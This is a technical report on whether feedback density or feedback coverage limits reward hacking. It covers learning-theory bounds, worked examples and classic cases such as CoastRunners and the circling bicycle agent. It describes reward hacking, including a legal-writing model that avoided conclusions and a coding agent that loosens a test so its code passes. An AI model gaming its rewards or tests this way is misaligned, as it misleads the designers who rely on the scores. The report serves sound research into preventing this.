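# Feedback density and feedback coverage: which limits the exploitation of proxy rewards?

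## What feedback density and feedback coverage mean

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and adjusts so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action, now usually a neural network. A state is the situation in which the policy acts, and an episode is one complete attempt at a task, from first state to last. When a language model answers a question, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each new word fragment (a token) is an action, and the episode ends when the answer is finished.

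The true reward of an episode is what the designers want from it. They can seldom measure all of it during training, so they optimise a proxy reward instead. The proxy may be a hand-written formula, a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second network that learns from people's judgements to predict the reward of behaviour that nobody has judged. Proxy exploitation, better known as reward hacking, occurs when the policy gains proxy reward through behaviour that lowers true reward.

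*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a language model for surface features of legal writing and set no penalty for avoiding a conclusion. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and hardly ever committed to a conclusion. On 84 held-out items, the share of answers in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole drop in accuracy. Answers reached the length limit before they reached that format, so the true reward, a check against the correct answer, would have given no signal on the policy's new behaviour.

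A natural remedy is richer feedback, but "richer" can mean two things.

### Density and coverage

Feedback is new information from a source of judgement, such as a person, a test or a teacher. Feedback density is how much of it arrives within one episode. It ranges from sparse outcome feedback, which gives one judgement for the whole episode, to dense process feedback, which gives a separate judgement for each step. A reward model that scores individual steps is called a process reward model, or PRM. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) uses "density" in this way. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) gives a related formal definition, the share of an environment's transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is typically zero. The two measures can differ, because a judge who marks a step as worthless gives feedback without adding to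 the density of reward.

Feedback coverage is the extent to which feedback has been given on the states the policy visits, or could come to visit, under optimisation. The states it could come to visit are harder to account for, because training changes where the policy goes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely represented, where superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. The concept of coverage comes from the theory of learning from fixed datasets. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) applies it to human preference data and measures it with a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of how often a policy gives a response to how often the data contain it. A low coefficient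 means good coverage.

Density and coverage can vary independently. An examiner who marks every line of a thousand proofs, all by one cautious student, gives dense feedback with narrow coverage. If the examiner instead gives a single grade to each of a thousand proofs by students with a wide range of habits and abilities, the feedback is sparse but its coverage is wide. The two properties are not completely separate, because line-by-line marks also provide information about half-finished proofs, which a final grade provides only indirectly. However, those half-finished proofs are limited to the ones students produced along the way.

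An early form of the distinction appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of "timesteps or episodes". Hiding timesteps lowers density, while hiding whole episodes can narrow coverage. A recent theoretical paper, *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026), makes a similar distinction about reward itself, between reward that comes late in an episode and reward that only a few actions earn. Either can occur without the other. In the paper's model of an agent learning to reach a target, learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions but did not grow with the number of time steps. This suggests that the term "sparse reward" covers problems that take very different amounts of time to learn. The result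 concerns learning speed when the reward is correct, so it leaves questions about exploitation open.

"Coverage" has other meanings in related work. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), it measures how often a model produces optimal responses. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, use it for the share of necessary turns in an episode that receive credit. They found that spreading a graded score evenly over all of a tool-using agent's turns beat a pass/fail score by 0.079 on their main held-out measure. Concentrating the same credit on the turns with visible progress reduced that gain by 0.053. In this report's terms, both results concern density and how training uses it.

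### The honest route, the lazy route and the loophole

Suppose an agent can complete a task by an honest route with true reward 0.8, a lazy route with true reward 0.3, or a loophole with true reward 0. The proxy is a reward model. Nobody has labelled the loophole, and the reward model gives it 1.0 because its results look finished.

Suppose the designers now collect a thousand step labels, all on the honest and lazy routes. The proxy becomes very accurate about both routes, including which step of the lazy route goes wrong. But it still assigns the loophole 1.0, so a policy that maximises the proxy still takes the loophole.

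They could instead collect 100 outcome labels, one per episode, with 45 on the honest route, 45 on the lazy one and 10 on the loophole. Each label equals the true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of n labels has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which is about 0.07 for 45 labels and 0.16 for 10.

| Route | True reward | Proxy after 1,000 step labels on two routes | Proxy after 100 outcome labels on all three |
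|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.07 |
| Lazy | 0.3 | about 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.07 |
| Loophole | 0 | 1.0 (a guess) | 0 ± 0.16 |

The gap between the honest route and the loophole is now more than four and a half standard errors. If the noise is normal and the label averages replace the old guess, the loophole ranks above the honest route only a few times in a million. Even with one label on the loophole instead of ten, the honest route would rank higher about 94% of the time. A tenth as many labels, each less informative, remove an exploit that the larger set left untouched. However, the example assumes away the hard part, which is getting somebody to take the loophole and then judge the result correctly.

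The reverse case is just as easy to build. Let the agent have two options, both well known to the designers: the honest route, and the same route with a shortcut at one step that lowers true reward by 0.05. Coverage is complete, and the trouble is that outcome labels with noise of 0.5 hide so small a difference. With n labelled episodes per option, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the noise in one label. For a gap Δ to reach two standard errors requires

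n = 8σ²/Δ².

With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives 800 episodes per option. With only 100 per option, the shortcut would look better than the honest route about 24% of the time, and training on that proxy would then teach the shortcut. If the designers label the step itself, with noise of 0.05, the formula gives 8 episodes per option.

A tenfold difference in noise is plausible. If an episode has a hundred steps and the judgement of each step carries independent noise of 0.05, the sum of the judgements has noise of 0.5. But a judge who marks every step of 8 episodes makes 800 judgements. Marking steps therefore reduces the number of episodes needed, but it reduces labour only when the judge knows which step to look at.

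An undetected shortcut also does less damage than the loophole, losing 0.05 an episode rather than 0.8. These numbers are invented, and a hidden shortcut could be worse than this one. But labels on a route limit how wrong the proxy can plausibly be there, while on a route without labels the only limit is the proxy's range.

### Scores from a frozen reward model

Once a reward model's parameters are frozen, its scores add no feedback, because they follow entirely from what the model has already learnt. It can easily score every step of a million new episodes, and the result looks like dense feedback with excellent coverage, but the model will still give the loophole 1.0 every time.

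Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain this using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. On-policy sampling, which draws from the policy being trained, produces new text, but the labels on that text are "merely imputed" by a model that learnt from the old off-policy data. They tested this on a summarisation task by having the policy write summaries for extra prompts and the reward model label them. This nearly tripled the training set but barely improved the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o.

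Such scores can still improve a policy. In the same study, the researchers took a policy that had already trained directly on the human preferences, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from it, and trained it further on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The policy improved, even though the reward model had learnt from the same preferences. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so the reward model learns something from the labels that direct training misses. The further training therefore makes better use of the old feedback, but it doesn't extend that feedback to anything it didn't already cover.

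### How many labels, and how accurate

A large number of labels does not guarantee good coverage, though people often use the number as a measure of it. Designers usually sample pairs of responses from a starting policy, ask people which they prefer, fit a reward model, and then optimise the policy against it, normally with a penalty on the KL divergence between the two policies (a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even an unlimited supply of such labels may not lead to the best policy. Training fits a reward model of limited capacity as closely as possible to human preferences over the starting policy's behaviour, and that fit is generally not the best one for behaviour that appears later. The argument depends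 on the model's limited capacity, because a model able to represent human judgement exactly would not have this problem, given endless data.

In a two-dimensional demonstration, the reward model was accurate near the initial policy but quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved away. True reward rose and then fell. Overoptimisation is continued training that raises a reward model's score while true reward falls. Researchers often study it in simulation, where a larger "gold" reward model replaces human judgement so that they can measure true reward.

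The placement of reward labels can matter more than their number. In the experiments in *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), a learner given a carefully chosen 15% of the rewards in a dataset generally outperformed one that simply imitated the behaviour in that dataset. The dataset's coverage of the states was a dominant factor in the final result.

Accuracy misleads for a different reason, which is that designers usually test a reward model on held-out labels from the same source as its training labels. The test therefore provides little information about behaviour that is rare in that source, and a high score is not reassuring if the labels themselves are biased. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats how well a reward model fits observed preferences and whether it is safe to optimise as separate questions.

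*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a proxy ranks most sampled pairs correctly but lowers true value when fully optimised. A model gives three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. When pairs of different outputs are drawn from this model, the proxy ranks about 92% of them correctly, because nearly every pair consists of the two common outputs. Fully optimising the proxy makes the model give the third output every time, which lowers the average true value from 0.74 to 0.4.

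*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar result from an attempt to repair a real reward model by retraining it on examples of the exploits it had rewarded. The old and new versions had similar average accuracy on the test set. When a policy was trained against the new version, its score on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the score the reward model gave it kept rising, mostly through exploits that had not appeared before.

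### Why some exploitation always remains possible

Suppose the designers do well on both counts and their proxy is close to the true reward everywhere. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising such a proxy could never do harm. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and unhackable if there is no such pair.

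Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it scores some better and worse outcomes equally but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2).

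That robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but most policies in practice are stochastic, meaning they choose actions with certain probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy for a non-trivial true reward is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or orders all policies exactly as the true reward does. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Small adjustments to a stochastic policy can shift those frequencies in any feasible direction, so unless the expected proxy and true rewards increase in the same direction, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones, does not help.

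In the three-route example, suppose the labels give the lazy route a value of 0.35 instead of its true value of 0.30, and give the other two routes their exact values. The proxy still ranks the routes correctly. A policy that takes the honest route 40% of the time and the loophole otherwise has a proxy value and a true value of 0.32. A policy that always takes the lazy route has a proxy value of 0.35 and a true value of 0.30. Because of this small error, switching from the first policy to the second raises proxy reward but lowers true reward.

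Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, provided the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem. For anything like a language model, the theorem implies that a perfectly safe proxy is close to unattainable. But it does not distinguish a loss of 0.02 from a loss of 0.8, or account for whether training would ever pass through the policies in question. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

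The practical question is how much exploitation remains. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* partly addresses this for learned models of an environment by counting only reversals in which each side's preference exceeds a chosen threshold. For the three routes, if the proxy's value for every route is within e of the true value, a policy change that raises proxy reward can lower true reward by at most 2e. When the loophole is unlabelled, e is 1 and this bound doesn't rule out any loss of true reward. With ten labels on the loophole, the typical error there is 0.16.

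The optimisation method also affects how much of the possible loss in true reward occurs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small exact model in which the proxy overrates two outputs that are poor and, at first, rare. True reward starts at 0.31. Reshaping the whole distribution of outputs raises it to about 0.67, but stronger optimisation then lowers it to 0.40. Selecting the output with the best proxy score from increasingly large samples raises true reward to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10, while a more restricted family of adjustments ends at 0.60. A second proxy in the same model has its largest error on an output that is already common. With this proxy, the first two methods lower true reward from the start, without any drift into unfamiliar behaviour.

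## What learning theory says about step labels and coverage

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost every proxy is open to some exploitation, but it doesn't quantify the loss. Learning theory can bound it, because the loss depends on the proxy's error on only two policies.

### The two errors that matter

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy reward. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward, and π̂ the policy that training chooses because it has the highest proxy reward. Adding and subtracting their proxy rewards splits the loss into three terms:

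J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle term cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes proxy reward. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best policy's reward plus the amount by which it overestimates π̂'s. The proxy's errors on other policies don't affect this bound. If training stops short of the maximum proxy reward, the middle term can be positive, but no larger than the shortfall.

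In the three-route example, before anyone labelled the loophole, the proxy scored the honest route correctly, so the first term is 0. The middle term is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and the last is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, so the loss is 0.8. A proxy that overrated every route by the same amount would cause no loss, because the first and last terms would cancel.

The same split works with the starting policy in place of π*, provided that training raised the proxy reward. It then bounds the harm from exploitation, which is how far true reward falls below its starting level. Designers usually have plenty of feedback on the starting policy, so the proxy's error there tends to be small, and most of the danger comes from overestimating the true reward of the final policy.

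That error is hard to control in advance. The final policy doesn't exist when designers collect the labels, and training selects for high proxy scores, which favours policies that the proxy overrates. A proxy with a small average error over many policies can still have a large error on the final policy. A guarantee must therefore hold for every policy that training might produce, unless the designers collect new labels on the final one.

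### Two ways to measure coverage

Let π_off be the policy that produced the labelled data, and let d^π(s, a) be the probability that an episode under π reaches state s and takes action a there. State-action concentrability is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, over all steps, states and actions:

C_sa(π) = max d^π(s, a) / d^π_off(s, a)

Trajectory concentrability, C_traj, is the same ratio for whole episodes. It is at least as large as the state-action ratio, because the probability of visiting a state and action is a sum over the episodes that pass through them, and a ratio of sums cannot exceed the largest of the individual ratios.

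C_traj can be exponentially larger than C_sa. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the state is just the step number, and the actions in the data were chosen by fair coin flips. A policy that always takes the first option takes it twice as often at each step as it appears in the data, so C_sa is 2. The coin flips produce the policy's complete episode with probability 1/2²⁰, so C_traj is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

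C_sa is small here only because the state keeps no record of earlier choices. If it recorded all of them, the last state would identify the whole episode, and C_sa would also be 1,048,576.

### Recovering step rewards from episode totals

C_sa is the natural measure of coverage for step labels, because a reward model's average squared error on another policy's states and actions is at most C_sa times its average squared error on those in the data. Outcome labels seem to need C_traj instead, because a reward model can match an episode's total reward while being 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next. By this reasoning, outcome feedback would be exponentially worse on long tasks.

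Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that C_sa is enough for outcome labels too. Their learner has n episodes from π_off, each with its total true reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a class R of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. It uses least squares to choose the candidate r̂ whose step rewards, summed over each episode, come closest to the recorded totals. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

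|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √( C_sa(π) · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |R| is the number of candidates and c is a constant. Because the bound holds for all policies at once, it applies to both π* and π̂, and so limits both errors in the split above.

A small example shows how total rewards can be enough to evaluate an episode that is missing from the data. Each episode has two halves. The first is A or B, and the second is C or D. The data contain AC with a total reward of 0.7, AD with 0.4 and BC with 0.5, but not BD. Replacing C with D after A lowers the total by 0.3. The second half starts from the same state after A or B, so the same replacement after B must also lower the total by 0.3, which makes BD worth 0.2. The step rewards remain ambiguous, because adding 0.1 to both A and B and subtracting it from both C and D fits the data equally well, but this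 doesn't change any policy's total. If the three recorded episodes are equally common, a policy that always produces BD has a C_sa of 3 and an infinite C_traj.

The proof extends this idea with the change of trajectory measure lemma of Jia and colleagues. The lemma bounds the average squared error in an episode's total under a new policy by about H³ · C_sa times the same average under the old policy. In the data, many different beginnings lead into a frequently visited state, and many different continuations lead out of it. By the Markov property, the future depends on the past only through the current state, so any continuation can follow any beginning. If the error in the total is nearly always small, the error over the beginnings must therefore be almost constant, and the error over the continuations must almost cancel it. States where this fails are rare in the data, and they are at most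 C_sa times as common under the new policy. In episodes that avoid these states, the errors in the individual steps nearly cancel.

Outcome labels can therefore reveal an exploit that combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, as long as each step's contribution to true reward depends only on its own state and action. Often the harm comes from the combination, as when a coding agent loosens a test and then submits code that passes it. To meet the condition in that case, the state at submission must record that the test was loosened. If the data contain no submission from such a state, C_sa is infinite.

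A language model is an extreme case because its state contains everything it has written. Jia and colleagues note that C_sa essentially becomes C_traj at the token level. The theorem still applies, but the coefficient can be enormous. Any useful guarantee for language models must then rely on the reward model giving similar texts similar scores, which the ratio does not account for.

### The price of coverage and the price of density

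The number of episodes needed to bring the bound down to ε is proportional to H³ · C_sa · log(|R|/δ) / ε², so raising C_sa from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the data needed by 100. The table starts from a dataset just large enough to bring the bound down to 0.05 when C_sa is 10.

| C_sa | Bound with the same data | Data needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1× |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 100× |
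| 100,000 | 5, which is useless because totals lie between 0 and 1 | 10,000× |
| Infinite (the policy reaches an unvisited state) | none | no amount is enough |

A policy can still succeed when the bound is infinite, since the reward model may happen to extrapolate correctly. But if R contains two candidates that assign an unvisited loophole rewards of 0 and 1 but agree everywhere else, neither the existing data nor more of the same kind can distinguish them.

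Jia and colleagues point out that any algorithm needs at least about C_sa/ε² samples in the worst case, and a task with a single decision shows why. If the data include some action once in every C_sa episodes, and it takes about 1/ε² noisy labels to tell whether that action is better or worse than the alternative by ε, the designers need about C_sa/ε² episodes. Each episode has only one step, so a step label and an outcome label are the same, and denser feedback cannot reduce the number of episodes needed.

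The same ratio measures how much larger a reward model's error can be under a policy than on the training data. If a loophole appears in one episode out of 10,000, and the reward model gives it 1 instead of 0 but is exactly right about everything else, its mean squared error on the data is 0.0001. For a policy that always takes the loophole, C_sa is 10,000 and the mean squared error is 1.

Feedback density has a much smaller effect in this setting. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) let each step earn a reward of up to 1, so totals can reach H. They proved that with C_sa held constant, learning from outcome labels takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better. The known lower bound for step labels is H³/ε². Ren and Xie's hardest case is a chain with one state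 per step and two actions, so the extra factor of H comes only from merging H rewards into one number.

On a ten-step task, then, step labels might reduce the number of episodes tenfold, while the number of judgements stays about the same.

Comparisons between two episodes can also replace totals, but they require more data, and how much more depends on the range of rewards. In Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons, widening the range from 1 to 3 multiplies the data needed for the same absolute error by about 27,000. When one episode is far better than another, nearly every judge prefers it, so the comparison provides little information about the size of the difference.

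Step scores also have to measure the right quantity. They are commonly produced without a human judge by restarting a policy many times from an intermediate state and averaging the outcomes. This estimates each action's Q-value, the total reward expected from that action onward. If training adds these estimates together as though they were step rewards, it counts some future reward twice. Suppose option A earns 0.5 at once and nothing later, while option B earns nothing at once and 0.4 at the next step. The Q-values are 0.5 and 0 along A's route, for a sum of 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.4 along B's, for a sum of 0.8. Training therefore chooses B, the worse option, even though every score is accurate.

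Jia and colleagues proved that this mistake can lose at least a third of the reward range. They also proved that a related score avoids it. This score, the advantage, is how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state, and maximising its sum gives the same best policy as the true reward. Their guarantee for an estimated advantage still contains a concentrability coefficient, because the estimates must be accurate wherever the new policy leads.

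### When the learner gathers its own data

The coverage of a fixed dataset can't change, but an online learner can act, receive labels and then decide what to try next. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) analyse this online setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* using coverability, which is the largest concentrability coefficient that any allowed policy would have with the best possible dataset. Coverability depends on the environment and the set of allowed policies, not on the data the designers hold. In the 20-step task with a forgetful state, choosing actions by coin flip gives the best dataset, and the coverability is 2. If the state records every choice and all policies are allowed, the coverability is 1,048,576.

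Their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov · H³/ε² episodes with outcome labels, where C_cov is the coverability, multiplied by a term for the size of the function classes. In each round, it searches for a reward function and a value function, which predicts the remaining reward from each state. It favours pairs that fit the totals seen so far and predict a high total from the start. It then runs the policy that the pair implies, sometimes switching to a fixed reference policy partway through, and adds the new totals to the data.

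This search is optimistic because the predicted total is, apart from small errors, at least as high as what the best policy earns. The loss in each round is therefore at most the amount by which the pair overestimates the total for its recommended policy, and the next labels measure that directly. If a loophole looks attractive, the learner takes it, receives a low label and lowers its estimate. Coverability limits how many times this can happen somewhere new. The learner has to take the loophole to find out that it is bad, which is acceptable only where one bad episode does no lasting harm.

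Comparable algorithms with step labels save at most about a factor of H in samples, so outcome feedback is nearly as good when coverability is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the joint search is computationally inefficient, so the result shows what the labels make possible but does not provide a practical method for training a large model.

The search has to be joint because a learner that fits a reward model first and explores second can get stuck. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which only the second choice matters. The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and an alternative.

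| | Step 1 | Step 2, option 1 | Step 2, option 2 | Total, option 1 | Total, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner has tried only option 2, both functions predict its total perfectly. If the fitting procedure breaks the tie in favour of the rival, option 2 looks better, so the learner chooses it again, and the new data fit the rival too. The training error is zero in every round, and the learner loses 0.01 per episode forever. The joint search avoids this loop because the true reward function also fits the data and predicts 0.40 for option 1, so the learner tries option 1 and observes its total. A single step label on the first step would also distinguish the two functions, since one predicts 0.20 there and the other predicts 0.

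The learner loses only 0.01 here, but it would be trapped even if the loss were much larger. If option 1 were really worth 0.90, a learner that simply maximised the rival's total would still choose option 2 and lose 0.51 per episode. This error underrates the best policy, whereas the loophole overrated the chosen one. Labels on the policy's own behaviour tend to correct overrating, because the policy goes where scores are too high, but they don't correct underrating, because the policy avoids whatever the proxy underrates.

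### Tasks that step labels make easier

Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which step labels have an exponential advantage over outcome labels. The learner first picks a direction in a space of d dimensions. The first reward rises as the pick gets closer to a hidden direction, and includes a bonus of 1/9 for picking the hidden direction itself. Apart from the bonus, the second reward falls by exactly as much as the first rises, so the total is 7/9 for the hidden direction and 2/3 for every other direction. With outcome labels, the learner can only try directions until it finds the right one, and for d = 100 the construction allows about 640 million directions. With step labels, each episode reveals how close the guess was, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough.

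This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, because each direction leads to its own state, which makes coverability exponential in d. Step labels succeed here because the learner knows the mathematical form of the reward, so a label on one direction gives information about all the others. In such a case, density can replace coverage. Relying on this to prevent exploitation would be risky, because a loophole is often a place where the usual relation between appearance and quality no longer holds.

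Several papers from 2026 also find large advantages for step labels, each by changing at least one of Jia and colleagues' assumptions. Ren and Xie drop the assumption that true reward is a sum. In their example, an episode earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Learning can then require on the order of 2^H episodes, even when C_sa is at most 2. With 20 steps and two options at each, random behaviour chooses correctly at every step about once in a million episodes, and every other episode is labelled 0. A label on each step would identify the right options almost immediately.

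The exponential growth can also be described as a failure of coverage. If the state records whether every step so far has succeeded, the final reward depends only on the last state and action, so the total reward is again a sum of per-step rewards. But random behaviour almost never reaches the last step with every earlier step successful, so C_sa is now about a million. Which description applies depends on what the state includes.

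*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers production lines and reasoning chains in which each stage makes the effects of earlier stages harder to detect. If each stage preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical signal, the number of outcome labels needed to judge a step k stages before the end grows as (1/η)^k. In one example, with a million outcomes, the earliest step that can be judged is about 110 steps before the end when η is 0.9 and about 32 when η is 0.7. Emadi argues that Jia and colleagues' result does not cover this setting because concentrability grows exponentially with the number of steps.

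By the same formulas, whether a step at that 110-step limit is good or bad changes the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If designers care only about the outcome, and later steps keep shrinking the difference, they lose little by not judging such a step. Step labels are essential when designers object to the step itself, such as a fabricated figure in a calculation that later work happens to replace.

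Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studies how to train a verifier, which judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues instead study how to train a policy. For a chain of n steps, Guo finds that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/log n, provided that different models can reach the same answers by different reasoning. With 20 steps, the factor is about 6.7, but each example needs 20 labels instead of one, so the total number of labels roughly triples. Guo regards the two results as compatible because Jia and colleagues' equivalence holds only up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

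Other gaps come from the training method. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses a tree of choices with a standard update rule and a policy that starts out random. When the only reward comes at the end, the policy changes only if it happens to sample the correct path. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a similar problem for policy gradients, the update rules used in much of the reinforcement learning of language models. Their signal-to-noise ratio falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and one simulated task took more than 12 million samples to produce a single success. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from data that already cover good behaviour.

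Vastola and Rajan found that late reward does not necessarily cause such a slowdown by itself. In their model, even the exponential delay from having few rewarded actions became polynomial when the environment varied greatly, because the variation acted as an implicit curriculum.

In all of these papers the reward is correct, and a policy that gets too little signal fails to improve. By contrast, a policy that exploits a proxy gets a strong signal to do the wrong thing.

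### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for policies require labels that are right on average. Jia and colleagues assume exact totals, while Ren and Xie, as well as Chen and colleagues, allow noise that averages zero. If judges consistently gave the loophole 0.9, the fitted reward would approach 0.9 as labels accumulated, and better coverage would make the mistake more certain rather than correct it.

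These results also require a class of reward functions that contains the truth or comes very close to it. Chen and colleagues allow a small error in the class, but the possible loss then includes a term proportional to C_cov · H² times that error. With ten steps, a coverability of 10 and an error of 0.001, this product is 1, which is the whole range of reward. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the truth and directly requires little extra data, since squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the data that Jia and colleagues' bound requires. But a larger class can also contain more candidates that assign the same rewards to all the labelled behaviour and different rewards to a loophole, and only labels on the loophole can rule out the wrong ones.

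## Adding intermediate rewards by hand

Designers added rewards within the episode by hand long before they trained reward models to do it. They usually do this to speed up learning, since an agent that starts out acting at random may almost never reach a reward that comes only at the end.

Agents can learn some tasks without intermediate rewards. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described an agent that controlled a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars and leaning. Its only feedback was a penalty each time it fell over. In the first 151 attempts of one run it never rode farther than 7 metres, and agents needed about 500 falls on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Randløv attributed this slowness partly to the sparse evaluation, but also saw a great advantage in it, because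 the designer only has to specify which states are good and which are bad, without knowing the right action in any of them. Intermediate rewards give up some of that advantage, because the designer must also decide which steps toward the goal to reward.

### The bicycle and the boat

An untrained rider soon falls over, so even a penalty given only for falling gives it plenty to learn from, but it will hardly ever reach a distant goal by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set their agent the harder task of balancing and riding to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around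 the starting point. It earned reward during the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost none during the other half.

If the reward was proportional to progress toward the goal, each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres would be rewarded as about 60 metres of progress. With the goal a kilometre away, 17 laps would earn more reward than riding to it.

Eighteen years later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Their agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and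 went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

Adding intermediate rewards is usually called reward shaping. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the boat as an example of shaping gone wrong, but according to OpenAI, the targets were part of the game's own scoring system, and nobody had added them to help the agent learn. This difference affects which fixes would work.

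In both cases the rule made sense for the behaviour its designers had in mind, which was a bicycle or a boat heading for the finish. But the rule also scored all other behaviour, as a frozen reward model does. OpenAI's researchers suggested that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have kept the boat from circling. A few low scores for circling the lagoon would have provided information that extra targets along the course could not.

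### Bonuses that cancel

A task with two places, A and B, illustrates the mistake. An episode starts in A and lasts at most 100 steps. From A, the agent can move to B or finish the task, which earns 10 and ends the episode. From B, it can only return to A. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each entry to B. Moving back and forth for 100 steps then earns 50, five times as much as finishing immediately. An agent that can count steps does better by looping for 98 steps and then finishing, for a total of 59.

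A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem. At 0.1 per entry, the endless loop earns only 5, but looping first and then finishing earns 14.9, so the agent still gains by stalling.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

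F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, entering B earns 1 and leaving it costs 1. Fifty laps earn nothing, and finishing still earns 10.

The same cancellation happens in every episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

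[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last terms remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between.

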